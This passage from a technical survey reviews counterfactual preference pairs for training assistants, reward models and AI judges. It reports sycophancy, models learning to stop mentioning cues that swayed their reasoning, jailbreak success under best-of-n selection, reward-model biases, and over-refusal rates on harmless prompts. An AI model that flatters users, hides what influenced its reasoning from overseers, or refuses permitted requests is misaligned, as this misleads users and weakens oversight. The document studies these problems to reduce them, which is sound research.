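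| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo, from scratch | 24.4% | 1,607 | −5.00 | +2.45 (imitation) |

The gain of 7.65 points closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo, but it required a different loss. DPO controls only the difference between the two scores, so it can succeed while making both answers less likely. APO-zero, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced in the same paper, pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down separately:

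loss = −σ( r(x, chosen) ) + σ( r(x, rejected) ).

APO-zero suits CLAIR, whose chosen answers are usually better than the assistant's own. A related method, APO-down, lowers both probabilities and suits chosen answers that are worse than the assistant's own. APO-zero does not solve the problem of stray differences, because both answers' scores start at zero and its first step therefore points in the same direction as DPO's.

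The comparison with Stronger Preferred is good evidence that keeping the rest of the text fixed helps. With APO-zero, answers written from scratch lowered the best score by 1.70 points, while revisions by the same model raised it by 7.65. The evidence that CLAIR beats an ordinary judge is weaker. On a second set of questions, released two months later, its lead over judged pairs of the assistant's own answers shrank from 3 points to 0.6 (5.95 against 5.35). On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, the judge's pairs did better. The researchers also picked the best checkpoint using the benchmark itself, which inflates every figure in the last two columns. The gain was also uneven, with accuracy rising from 34.3% to 49.2% on the trivia questions but falling from 43.7% to 39.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

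The revisions were not very minimal either. On average, fewer than half of the distinct words in a pair appear in both answers, only slightly more than when the assistant answers twice. This may be partly because the instruction to be "more engaging" encourages changes of style. The assistant wrote every rejected answer and GPT-4 Turbo wrote every chosen one, so any GPT-4 Turbo habit that remains despite the instructions is a cue for quality in all 29,000 pairs. Both models are now several generations old. A newer reviser may be better at following the instruction to copy, but it would still write only the chosen answers.

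### Opposite prompts

Having one model write both answers avoids the problem of authorship. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) made two prompts for each conversation, identical except for a short description of the assistant, such as "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other, so that the answers would differ mainly in the intended attribute. The same base model, LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B, completed both, and the answer to the positive prompt became the chosen one without any further check. The researchers then trained a preference model on the pairs and used its scores to train LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

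The usual alternative at the time was to sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a model which was better. With a weak model, the two answers were often equally bad, and the choice between them was close to random. In one example, the user wants to spread a damaging claim about someone, and both answers sampled this way help the user do it. With RLCD, the chosen answer warns that the claim is probably false, and the rejected one encourages the user to spread it.

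When LLaMA-7B wrote the pairs, human raters preferred the resulting assistant on harmlessness, by 5.62 to 3.38, where 4.5 each is a tie. When LLaMA-30B wrote them, the scores were closer, at 4.71 to 4.29. The labels were far from perfect in both cases. On harmlessness, the preference models agreed with human choices only 52.4% and 55.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models trained on a judge's verdicts did worse than guessing.

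Yang and colleagues also tried keeping the same pairs but having the model judge the answers instead of labelling them by their prompts. With LLaMA-7B, this did much worse, and GPT-4 preferred the original method in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. With LLaMA-30B, the two methods were about level on harmlessness and helpfulness, and using the model's judgments worked better for story outlines. So the case for labelling answers by their prompts was strongest when models were poor judges, which is less of a problem now.

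Because one model writes both answers, its general habits appear in both and cannot predict the label. The instructions can still cause unwanted differences. A model told to play a harmful assistant may also become flippant or brief, and since neither answer is an edit of the other, their tone and choice of facts can differ.

### A stronger model against a weaker one

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used neither editing nor special prompts. A small model writes the chosen answer and an even smaller one writes the rejected answer. They hypothesize that an assistant can learn from the difference in quality even when it already writes better answers than either model.

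Training Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter assistant, to prefer the answers of Qwen 2.5 3B over those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it on its standard dataset, which used much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0. When GPT-4o judged the small models' pairs, it preferred the 3B model's answer 80.5% of the time.

In the same paper, Geng and colleagues tested the effect of a single stray difference. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. They trained it with DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two. Training the model to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings,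 it was almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond the number of headings in the training data. A reviser's habit of adding one extra heading could presumably have the same effect, though real pairs contain many other differences that compete with it.

Developers have since used the method at scale. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, part of the training data paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model wrote longer answers, so the team filtered the chat data to keep paired answers within 100 tokens of each other in length. This filter addresses only one unintended difference between the answers, and someone had to notice that difference before the team could filter for it.

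Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much such differences reveal. Let f be a feature that should not matter, such as the use of bullet points, and let p_chosen and p_rejected be the shares of chosen and rejected answers that have it. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when both answers have it or neither does, can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

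1/2 + 1/2 · | p_chosen − p_rejected |.

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30% (invented figures), the accuracy is 75%. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't change it. Curci and colleagues derive the formula for answers that two models write independently, but it depends only on the two shares, so it also holds when one answer is an edited copy of the other, as in CLAIR. Copying helps in CLAIR because it keeps the shares close for any feature that the reviser leaves alone.

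In their data, Qwen3-4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs. For two pairs of models, the researchers also trained a simple classifier on answers to school maths problems, using only formatting features and not length. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a chosen answer above a rejected one when both are picked at random, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for the other.

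Training on data from single pairs of models also gave poor results. On a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, such data lowered the average of four benchmarks by 0.14 points on average, while a dataset of many models' answers ranked by a judge raised it by 4.80. This conflicts with what Geng and colleagues found, and the reason is not settled because the two studies used different student models and different pairs. The comparison also doesn't isolate style, because the better dataset used a judge as well as more models. A further experiment came closer to isolating style by drawing answers from nine models without a judge. This improved the average for three of four student models, but by much less than the judged data did. Curci and colleagues did not run the decisive test, which would be to remove the stylistic differences directly and retrain.

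### A harmful request and its harmless neighbour

In the methods so far, the prompt stays the same and the answers differ. The prompts can also differ, which is useful for refusals, where an assistant has to decline one request and answer another on the same subject.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Training it on refusals alone worked badly. In one version, the refusal rate on the targeted requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but the refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous, also rose from 2% to 74%.

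To teach the model the boundary between harmful and benign requests, the researchers had a generator turn each harmful request into two new prompts, a harmful paraphrase and a benign neighbour. One neighbour asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, while its harmful counterpart asks for an argument that the agency acted maliciously. Qwen3-8B wrote the responses to both kinds of prompt, with an added instruction to refuse the harmful ones. Training made these refusals more likely. On benign prompts, it kept the model behaving as before by using a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy.

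The test used 1,539 held-out pairs. Adding 4,986 benign neighbours to the training data cut refusals of benign prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%. Correct refusals of harmful prompts also fell, but by much less, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

A model wrote both prompts in every pair, so a student can't tell them apart by authorship, but it might be able to by form. In both of the paper's example pairs, the benign prompt is a question and the harmful one is a command. A student could score well by answering questions and refusing commands, and the held-out pairs would not reveal this because the same generator wrote them. Another result is consistent with this concern. In a comparison with a checked version of the benign neighbours, false refusals on held-out pairs fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, while false refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. López-Ávila and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the pairs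 act mainly near the boundary they describe. That is plausible, but a shortcut tied to the generator's phrasing would produce the same numbers. A test with harmful questions and harmless commands would distinguish between these explanations.

It also mattered which model wrote the answers. When the researchers replaced another model's answers to ordinary benign prompts with Qwen3-8B's own, false refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. They had also checked the new answers for refusals, so switching models may not explain the whole drop.

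### The same answer with and without a cue

Refusal pairs are label-flipping pairs, because the right response changes with the prompt. Consistency training uses neutral pairs. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The clean prompt is a multiple-choice question. The other prompt adds a misleading cue, for instance that the user likes answer A, when A is wrong. The model first answers the clean prompt, and training then makes it more likely to give that answer, word for word, to the prompt with the cue:

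loss = −log π( answer to the clean prompt | prompt with the cue ).

The student wrote the only answer in the pair, and the cue is inserted into an existing question. There is no rejected answer from a different author, so an author's style can't mark the better one. The answer also stays current as the student changes. When Irpan and colleagues used old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the results were worse on nearly every model they tested.

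Consistency training made the models less sycophantic without lowering their accuracy on ordinary questions. The researchers also tried DPO, using the answer to the clean prompt as the chosen response and the answer to the cued prompt as the rejected one. DPO worked very well on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but was the worst method on the most capable one, Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these methods can correct a mistake that the model already makes on the clean prompt, because they train it to give the same answer to the cued prompt.

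Even these pairs can unintentionally teach a model not to mention the cue, whether or not it has stopped following it. The model learns to copy answers to the clean prompt, which never mention the cue because that prompt doesn't contain one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, tested for this in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, looking only at questions where the cue had switched the answer to the wrong option. After consistency training, both models mentioned the cue much less often, including for kinds of cue that were not in the training data. This would make it harder to find out what influenced a model by reading its reasoning.

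Their alternative compares how often the model picks the suggested option and leaves the wording free. Suppose the model picks it 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without. Each sampled response to the cued prompt then gets the reward

−(0.40 − 0.05) × (T − 0.40),

where T is 1 if the response picks the suggested option and 0 if it does not. That gives −0.21 for following the cue and +0.14 for resisting it. As the two rates converge, the reward goes to zero. On kinds of cue outside the training data, this method reduced cue-following as much as consistency training did in Llama and more in GPT OSS, and neither model became significantly less likely to mention those cues. GPT OSS did mention the cue less often for the one kind it had trained on. The method needed only 64 questions instead of about 2,000, but the model had to answer each of them 256 times.

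### Rewriting the reasoning to admit the cue

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) starts from the same pair of prompts, but trains the model to disclose in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, when the cue changed that answer. The training isn't meant to stop the model from following the cue.

The model answers a question with a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one option, and then answers it without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question together with the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the first model answered without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If it is wrong, an untrained copy of the first model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly.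 For an example with a rewrite, the loss is roughly

loss = −R log p(rewritten reasoning and answer) − 0.4 R log( 1 − p(original reasoning and answer) ).

The first term makes the rewrite more likely, and the second makes the original less likely. The weight R is larger when the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from the one based on the answer alone.

In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and adds that the answer is probably no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b reasoned its way to "no" without mentioning that the user's opinion had determined its answer. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally say yes, but would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

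On natural language inference questions, the share of cue-influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts score detection by the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers detected and the share of uninfluenced answers correctly identified as such. This score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning without rewrites took more than ten.

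The improvement was narrow in some respects. When a model wrote more general changes to the questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. With cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of one. The model could fit the training examples with these negative cues perfectly, but it did not generalise to new questions.

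As in CLAIR, the rewrite is always the preferred member of the pair and the original is always the dispreferred one. Here the student model writes the revisions before it is trained, so they should be closer in style to the originals than GPT-4 Turbo's revisions were to Llama's answers. The dataset also includes many positive examples that were not rewritten, because in a typical run with cues about 80% of the reasoning was faithful from the start. Length was also a weak clue to which text was the rewrite: the average chain of thought went from 137 words before training to 133 after, while reinforcement learning without rewrites raised it to 187. Hase and Potts also tried the simulator model as the rewriter, and the results hardly changed.

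## Counterfactual pairs for reward models and AI judges

Training an assistant magnifies the errors of the model that scores its answers. A film review classifier that overrates the word "romantic" gets some reviews wrong, but when a reward model overrates long answers, the assistant learns to write longer ones whether or not the extra length is useful. Many developers train a reward model or have a language model judge answers, and correcting the errors of these scorers has become a main use of counterfactual pairs.

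The errors start in the comparisons, because people often choose answers with features that merely accompany quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection of training data for reward models. When only one of the two answers was a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Such data can't show whether people preferred the list format or the answer was better for other reasons.

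Reward models then rely on these features where they carry no information. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy when the researchers added sycophantic phrasing to a test set. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues had five reward models compare correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. AI judges have similar biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain text with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, bold type and bullet points. On 30 pairs, four of five judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

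### Five biases, measured against people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which they define as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they needed questions that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they needed research questions, to which a vague answer is clearly worse.

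GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to increase a particular feature, such as sycophancy. A sycophantic answer about exercise might open with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The researchers paired the rewritten answer with a second rewrite that removed the feature, so that both texts would have GPT-4o's habits. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

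For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | mᵢ − hᵢ |.

Skew is how often the model favours the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. The right skew is the human rate, (1/N) Σ hᵢ, not 50%, because some answers are better as lists. But a model can match the human rate and still be miscalibrated. If the model and the human majority each favour flattery in half the pairs, but in opposite halves, their skews are equal and miscalibration is 100%.

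Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on Skywork data. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often. *Judging the Judges* reported a much lower figure for markdown, 57%, using very few pairs and different ones, so a preference for lists may be an error on one set of questions but not on another. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

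### Training against a named feature

To repair the reward models, the researchers took Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer over this new version. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature.

This makes the rewriter's task fairly easy. People have already decided which answer is better and the researchers have named the feature, so GPT-4o only has to recognise flattery or jargon well enough to add it. The method can't correct a bias that nobody has named. It also assumes that the addition doesn't improve the answer. That may be false for length, because a longer answer may include a fact the original lacked.

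*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested how much this assumption matters, using a similar method that adds biases to rejected answers and then removes any pair in which the addition reversed the preference. Without that check, the trained judge did worse on a test of judge biases and on most general tests. Bharadwaj and colleagues list no such check among the stages of their method. *DynaCF* (2026) changes surface features with fixed rules instead of free-form rewriting. Rule-based changes are more predictable, but they are limited to features that someone can write a rule for.

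The repair pairs also differ in more ways than a counterfactual pair should. The chosen and rejected answers were already different texts before the feature was added to the rejected one. Pairing the rejected answer with its own flattering version, and labelling the two a tie, would isolate the flattery.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and the human rate fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, hardly changed. But the results varied widely between features. Changes in the table are in percentage points. The last column is the share of pairs on which all three human judges agreed, calculated from the published agreement rates.

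| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for that change | Unanimous human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 | 57% |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 | 32% |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 | 16% |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 | 22% |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 | 42% |

Vagueness and jargon account for nearly all the improvement. The vagueness questions required expert knowledge, so three authors judged those pairs. The largest gain is therefore in agreement with people who had already defined vagueness as a flaw.

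Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also reduced the skew, to 45.2% for length and about 23% for jargon. Both were still above the human rates, and the RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

### Did the training overcorrect?

Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models chose structured answers about as often as people did and flattering answers less often, so lowering either rate moved it away from the human rate.

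The training data makes this explanation plausible because every new pair counts against the feature and none shows when to stop penalizing it. The results for structure are also consistent with this explanation. Per hundred pairs, the models dropped a net 10 preferences for structure, and their disagreements with people rose by 4.7. If every changed verdict was a dropped preference for structure, people had shared about 7 of the 10.

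However, neither increase is clearly different from zero, as the intervals in the table show. (The researchers calculated the intervals as if the results before and after training came from different pairs. They came from the same pairs, so a paired test might give narrower ones.)

The human verdicts behind the sycophancy result may also be mostly noise. The three judges were unanimous on only about 22% of those pairs, while three coin tosses all match 25% of the time, though the comparison is rough because people could also vote for a tie. A small change in how often models disagree with such verdicts means little. Even if the verdicts are sound, lowering the skew was the wrong remedy. The models favoured flattery less often than people did but disagreed with them on four pairs in ten, so their main error was in which flattering answers they chose.

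Fein and colleagues provide better evidence of overcorrection. They had Llama 3.1 8B write a wrong answer, a right answer and a wordier version of the right answer for each of a set of school maths problems. The right answers averaged 171 words and the wordy versions 477. An older reward model was no better than chance at ranking the shorter right answers above the wrong ones, but it usually ranked the wordy right answers above the wrong ones. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen the training data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

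A repair can also shift a model's reliance to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, neither of which happened without the penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a repair succeeded, overcorrected or caused a shift to another bias, because training leads the assistant to write different answers from those in the set. They recommend optimising assistants against the repaired reward model and measuring several features of the results. They surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none had enough reported evidence to show success. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their repaired models only on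 fixed sets of answers, so their results don't rule out a shift to another bias.

### CROME: editing what makes an answer good

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes CROME, a Google DeepMind method in which a language model names the attributes that make an answer good and edits those attributes, so nobody has to name the biases.

The process started with about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the chosen and rejected answers and named five attributes, such as accuracy and completeness, along with the elements of an answer that raise or lower each one. It then rewrote the rejected answer to improve one attribute at a time, and the chosen answer to worsen one at a time. This gave about ten label-flipping pairs per question, each consisting of an answer and its edited version. A further prompt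 was used to check whether the edit had changed only the intended attribute.

CROME also uses neutral pairs, made without rewriting. It attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Two answers about global warming are equally useless to someone who asked about cooking, so a reward model that scores one higher must be responding to something other than usefulness, perhaps length or layout. These pairs can be made without knowing which feature is responsible.

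Before training, the researchers discarded pairs that an ordinary reward model already handled well. They dropped a label-flipping pair if that model gave the right answer a probability of at least 80%, and a tie if it gave each answer a probability between 30% and 70%. The final dataset was about 3.5 times the size of the original.

If d is the difference between the two answers' scores, with the better answer first where there is one, the intended loss is

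loss = −Σ log σ(d) + λ Σ T(d), where T(d) = −½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ].

The first sum covers the original and edited pairs, the second covers the ties, and the researchers set λ to 1. T(d) is smallest at d = 0, where it equals log 2 (about 0.69), and rises to 1.13 at d = 2. Its slope is σ(d) − ½, so a larger gap between tied answers produces a stronger push towards equal scores. The published formula has a minus sign before λ, which would reward the model for scoring tied answers as differently as possible. The researchers describe the opposite aim, so the minus sign looks like a mistake.

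CROME requires much more of its rewriter than the previous method did. Gemini has to identify what makes an answer good, then change one of those attributes without changing the others. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a table showing two possible causes of global warming, and Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format is reasonable here because the user asked for a table. But the prompt requires five attributes for every question, and if Gemini lists format where it doesn't matter, CROME will train the reward model to value a spurious feature.

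The attributes in this example also overlap. To make the answer less clear, Gemini deleted the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat. Under its own list, such explanations also count towards completeness, but the edit passed the check.

In several of its edits, Gemini also kept the chosen answer's false claim that land reflects less sunlight after people clear a forest. Cleared land usually reflects more. The edit meant to be less concise also passed, even though Gemini had added that the sunlight "is reflected back, causing warming", which contradicts the claim just before it.

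### What the theorem assumes

Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, editing only the attributes that determine an answer's quality would be enough. They assume that there are k such attributes and ℓ spurious ones, each either present or absent, and that the true reward depends only on the quality attributes, individually and in pairs. Each edit reverses one quality attribute and leaves the spurious ones unchanged, so the separate effects of the spurious attributes cancel when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's.

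With m edited pairs, and leaving out constants, the error in the learned weights is at most about

‖θ_rest‖₁ · [ 1/k + √( log(k + ℓ) / m ) ].

Here ‖θ_rest‖₁ is the total size of the true weights outside the largest few. If only those few matter, it is zero and the method recovers the true reward exactly. The number of spurious features appears only inside a logarithm. With five quality attributes, going from 100 spurious features to 10,000 increases the square root by about 40%, and doubling the number of pairs would cancel the increase.

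The theorem's weak point is its assumption that changing a quality attribute never changes a spurious one. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that real edits do this. Making an answer clearer, for example, may also make it longer. They added the ties to deal with such changes, but the theorem does not cover ties. It also assumes that the true difference in reward is known for every pair, while the training data only records which answer is better.

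### Results, and a change of writer

The main tests used Gemma 2 9B as the student, in a version that reads both answers together and picks one. The table compares CROME with training on the original comparisons alone and with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs made with answers to other questions. The hard chat, safety and reasoning columns are parts of RewardBench. reWordBench repeats its comparisons after changes that should not matter, such as paraphrasing or extra quotation marks. (The benchmark was not public, so the researchers rebuilt it from its description.)

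| Training data | RewardBench | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 81.22% | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% | 59.97% |
| RRM | 82.54% | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% | 64.68% |
| CROME, Gemini 2.0 Flash as writer | 87.84% | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% | 72.71% |
| CROME, Gemma 3 27B as writer | 85.15% | 68.75% | 83.51% | 91.13% | 67.90% |

When Gemini wrote the pairs, CROME gained most on safety and reasoning. It did slightly worse than RRM on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons (74.02% against 75.20%), as expected if some shortcuts still work on data from the same source. With a student that scores each answer separately, CROME led RRM by only 2 points on RewardBench and did worse on hard chat.

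Srivastava and colleagues also replaced Gemini with Gemma 3 27B, an open model, for both naming the attributes and writing the edits. CROME still beat RRM overall, and they suggest that its strength doesn't come only from the rewriter's knowledge. But its lead fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench, so using Gemini rather than Gemma accounts for at least half the original lead. Random variation in training is unlikely to explain the drop, since CROME's RewardBench average varied by only about 0.1 points between runs with Gemini's data. Because Gemma did both jobs, the experiment doesn't show whether it chose worse attributes or wrote worse edits.

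The researchers also used the reward models to select the best of several answers to harmful requests. With two answers to choose from, attacks succeeded between 32% and 33% of the time with all three models. With 32 answers, the success rate rose to 39.4% with CROME, 41.7% with RRM and 42.1% with the ordinary reward model.

All three kinds of ties that the researchers tried did better than CROME without ties. One kind uses the irrelevant question. In another, the rewriter paraphrases an answer. In the third, it gives the rejected answer the same content as the chosen one but keeps the rejected answer's style. Irrelevant questions gave the best RewardBench average, and matched content gave the best reWordBench average.

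A gap in the use of irrelevant questions may explain this. The researchers say that training on irrelevant questions teaches a reward model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. A model could learn this and still overrate bullet points in relevant answers. Matched content addresses relevant answers directly, but it depends on the rewriter reproducing the content faithfully, and the researchers found that the match was imperfect.

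CROME's list of attributes can also miss errors peculiar to one reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to search for such errors. To find good answers that the reward model underrates, they take likely next words from a language model trained to give good answers and favour those that lower the score. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, they use a second language model trained on reversed preferences. They then retrain the reward model on the answers it ranked wrongly, with the correct labels.

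In the paper's tests, prompting a model with named attributes found overrated bad answers but not underrated good ones. The paper's search method found both. It doesn't require knowing which attributes matter, but it assumes that the good answers stay good while the search lowers their scores.

### Pairs for small judges

A judge can also check one answer at a time against a fixed criterion, such as whether an assistant made up a value when calling a tool. Small models suit this task because they use little enough compute to check every step of an agent's work. In ordinary training data, though, passing and failing answers usually respond to different questions, so they differ in many ways besides the criterion. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) add a counterfactual for each answer.

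DeepSeek-V3.2 reads the question, the criterion and the labelled answer, and writes another answer that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1, the auditor, then compares the two answers twice, in opposite orders, so that a preference for the first position can't decide the result. The program keeps the pair only if both verdicts agree with the original label. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The researchers used an auditor other than the student model because an independent checker is more reliable, though the writer and auditor come from the same company.

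The student, Qwen3-8B, trains on the original single answers and on the pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. After training, it receives only one answer at a time. Zangooei and colleagues trained a separate version for each of six criteria. The table shows macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the two labels equally, and includes the writer model's score for judging the same test answers without training. The acceptance rates are calculated from the published training set sizes.

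| Criterion | DeepSeek-V3.2, the writer | Student, single answers only | Student, with pairs | Share of answers with an accepted pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as AI-written | 30.1 | 71.0 | 74.2 | 99% |
| Criminal content | 78.9 | 89.4 | 91.3 | 95% |
| Harmful content | 84.0 | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92% |
| Hallucination | 80.9 | 94.9 | 99.6 | 94% |
| Tool parameters | 83.3 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 88% |
| Correctness | 73.7 | 94.5 | 97.7 | 85% |
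| Average | 71.8 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 91% |

The pairs added 2.5 points on average. The student outscored Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best untrained frontier model in the comparison, which averaged 78.6, but most of that lead came from ordinary training on labelled answers.

An earlier method trained one model on single answers and another on pairs, then averaged their weights. The averaged model scored 86.6, lower than a model trained on single answers alone. Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference between averaging and joint training by the curvature of the loss. Averaging moves every weight the same fraction of the way towards the model trained on pairs, even where the pairs provide no information. Joint training can keep those weights at the values learned from single answers and change only the weights that the pairs constrain.

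The evidence for the gain is limited. The researchers trained each version only once, so the variation they report comes from repeated testing of the same model. Training with pairs also used about twice as many examples, and they did not compare it with training on an equal number of non-counterfactual pairs built from the same questions.

The correctness result may also be inflated. Each question in that dataset has one correct and one incorrect answer, and the researchers split the data between training and test sets by answer rather than by question. When only the correct answer was in the training set, the writer produced an incorrect answer to the same question, which may have resembled the one in the test set.

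This method assumes less about the writer than CROME does, because the criterion and the original label are given. The writer doesn't have to be a good judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 30.1 at judging whether a text reads as AI-written, when random guessing would score about 50. Yet 99% of the answers for that criterion ended up with an accepted pair, and the student still improved. The auditor only has to tell which of two answers fits the criterion better, which it can do even if the new answer hasn't changed enough to flip the label.

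The method relies on the writer to keep everything else the same, and the auditor's comparison doesn't test for that. In the paper's example, the question is how to pickpocket a stranger, and the original answer reads like the rules of a video game, with the player "within 10 feet" of the target. The counterfactual is a refusal that offers advice on protecting belongings. The two answers differ in length, tone and subject, and a judge that had only learned to spot refusals would judge the pair correctly.

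## What the student fails to learn when the rewriter edits only some relevant features

If every safe answer in a judge's training pairs is a refusal, the judge may not learn what else can make an answer safe. The same can happen whenever a rewriter keeps changing the same feature. Joshi and He give an example from natural language inference in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children near the lady are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis turns this entailment into a contradiction, and so would changing "two" to "three". But a student trained only on the first edit sees "two" once with each label, so the number looks as uninformative as "lady". When a later hypothesis mentions three children,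 the student may miss the contradiction.

### A student with three features

Joshi and He work this out in a simple statistical model. The numbers used here to illustrate it are invented, but they fit the paper's assumptions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example x has three features. The features average 0.6, 0.8 and 1 when the label is +1, and −0.6, −0.8 and −1 when it is −1. Each feature varies independently around its average, with a variance of 1. The first two features are robust. The third is the best single guide to the label in the training data, but it is spurious, because its averages may be different in other data.

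The student gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and answers +1 if the total is positive. It chooses its weights w by least squares, which minimises the average of (y − w·x)². If μ is the list of averages (0.6, 0.8, 1), the solution is

w = E[x xᵀ]⁻¹ E[x y] = (I + μμᵀ)⁻¹ μ = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²),

where I is the identity matrix and ‖μ‖² is the sum of the squared averages, here 0.36 + 0.64 + 1 = 2. Each weight is therefore a third of the feature's average, which gives 0.20, 0.27 and 0.33. The spurious feature gets the largest weight.

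A rewriter makes a counterfactual by adding an edit vector z to an example and reversing its label. The best edit shifts each robust feature by the distance between its averages in the two classes and leaves the spurious feature unchanged. For a positive example, this edit is z = (−1.2, −1.6, 0). The student then trains on both the originals and the edited copies.

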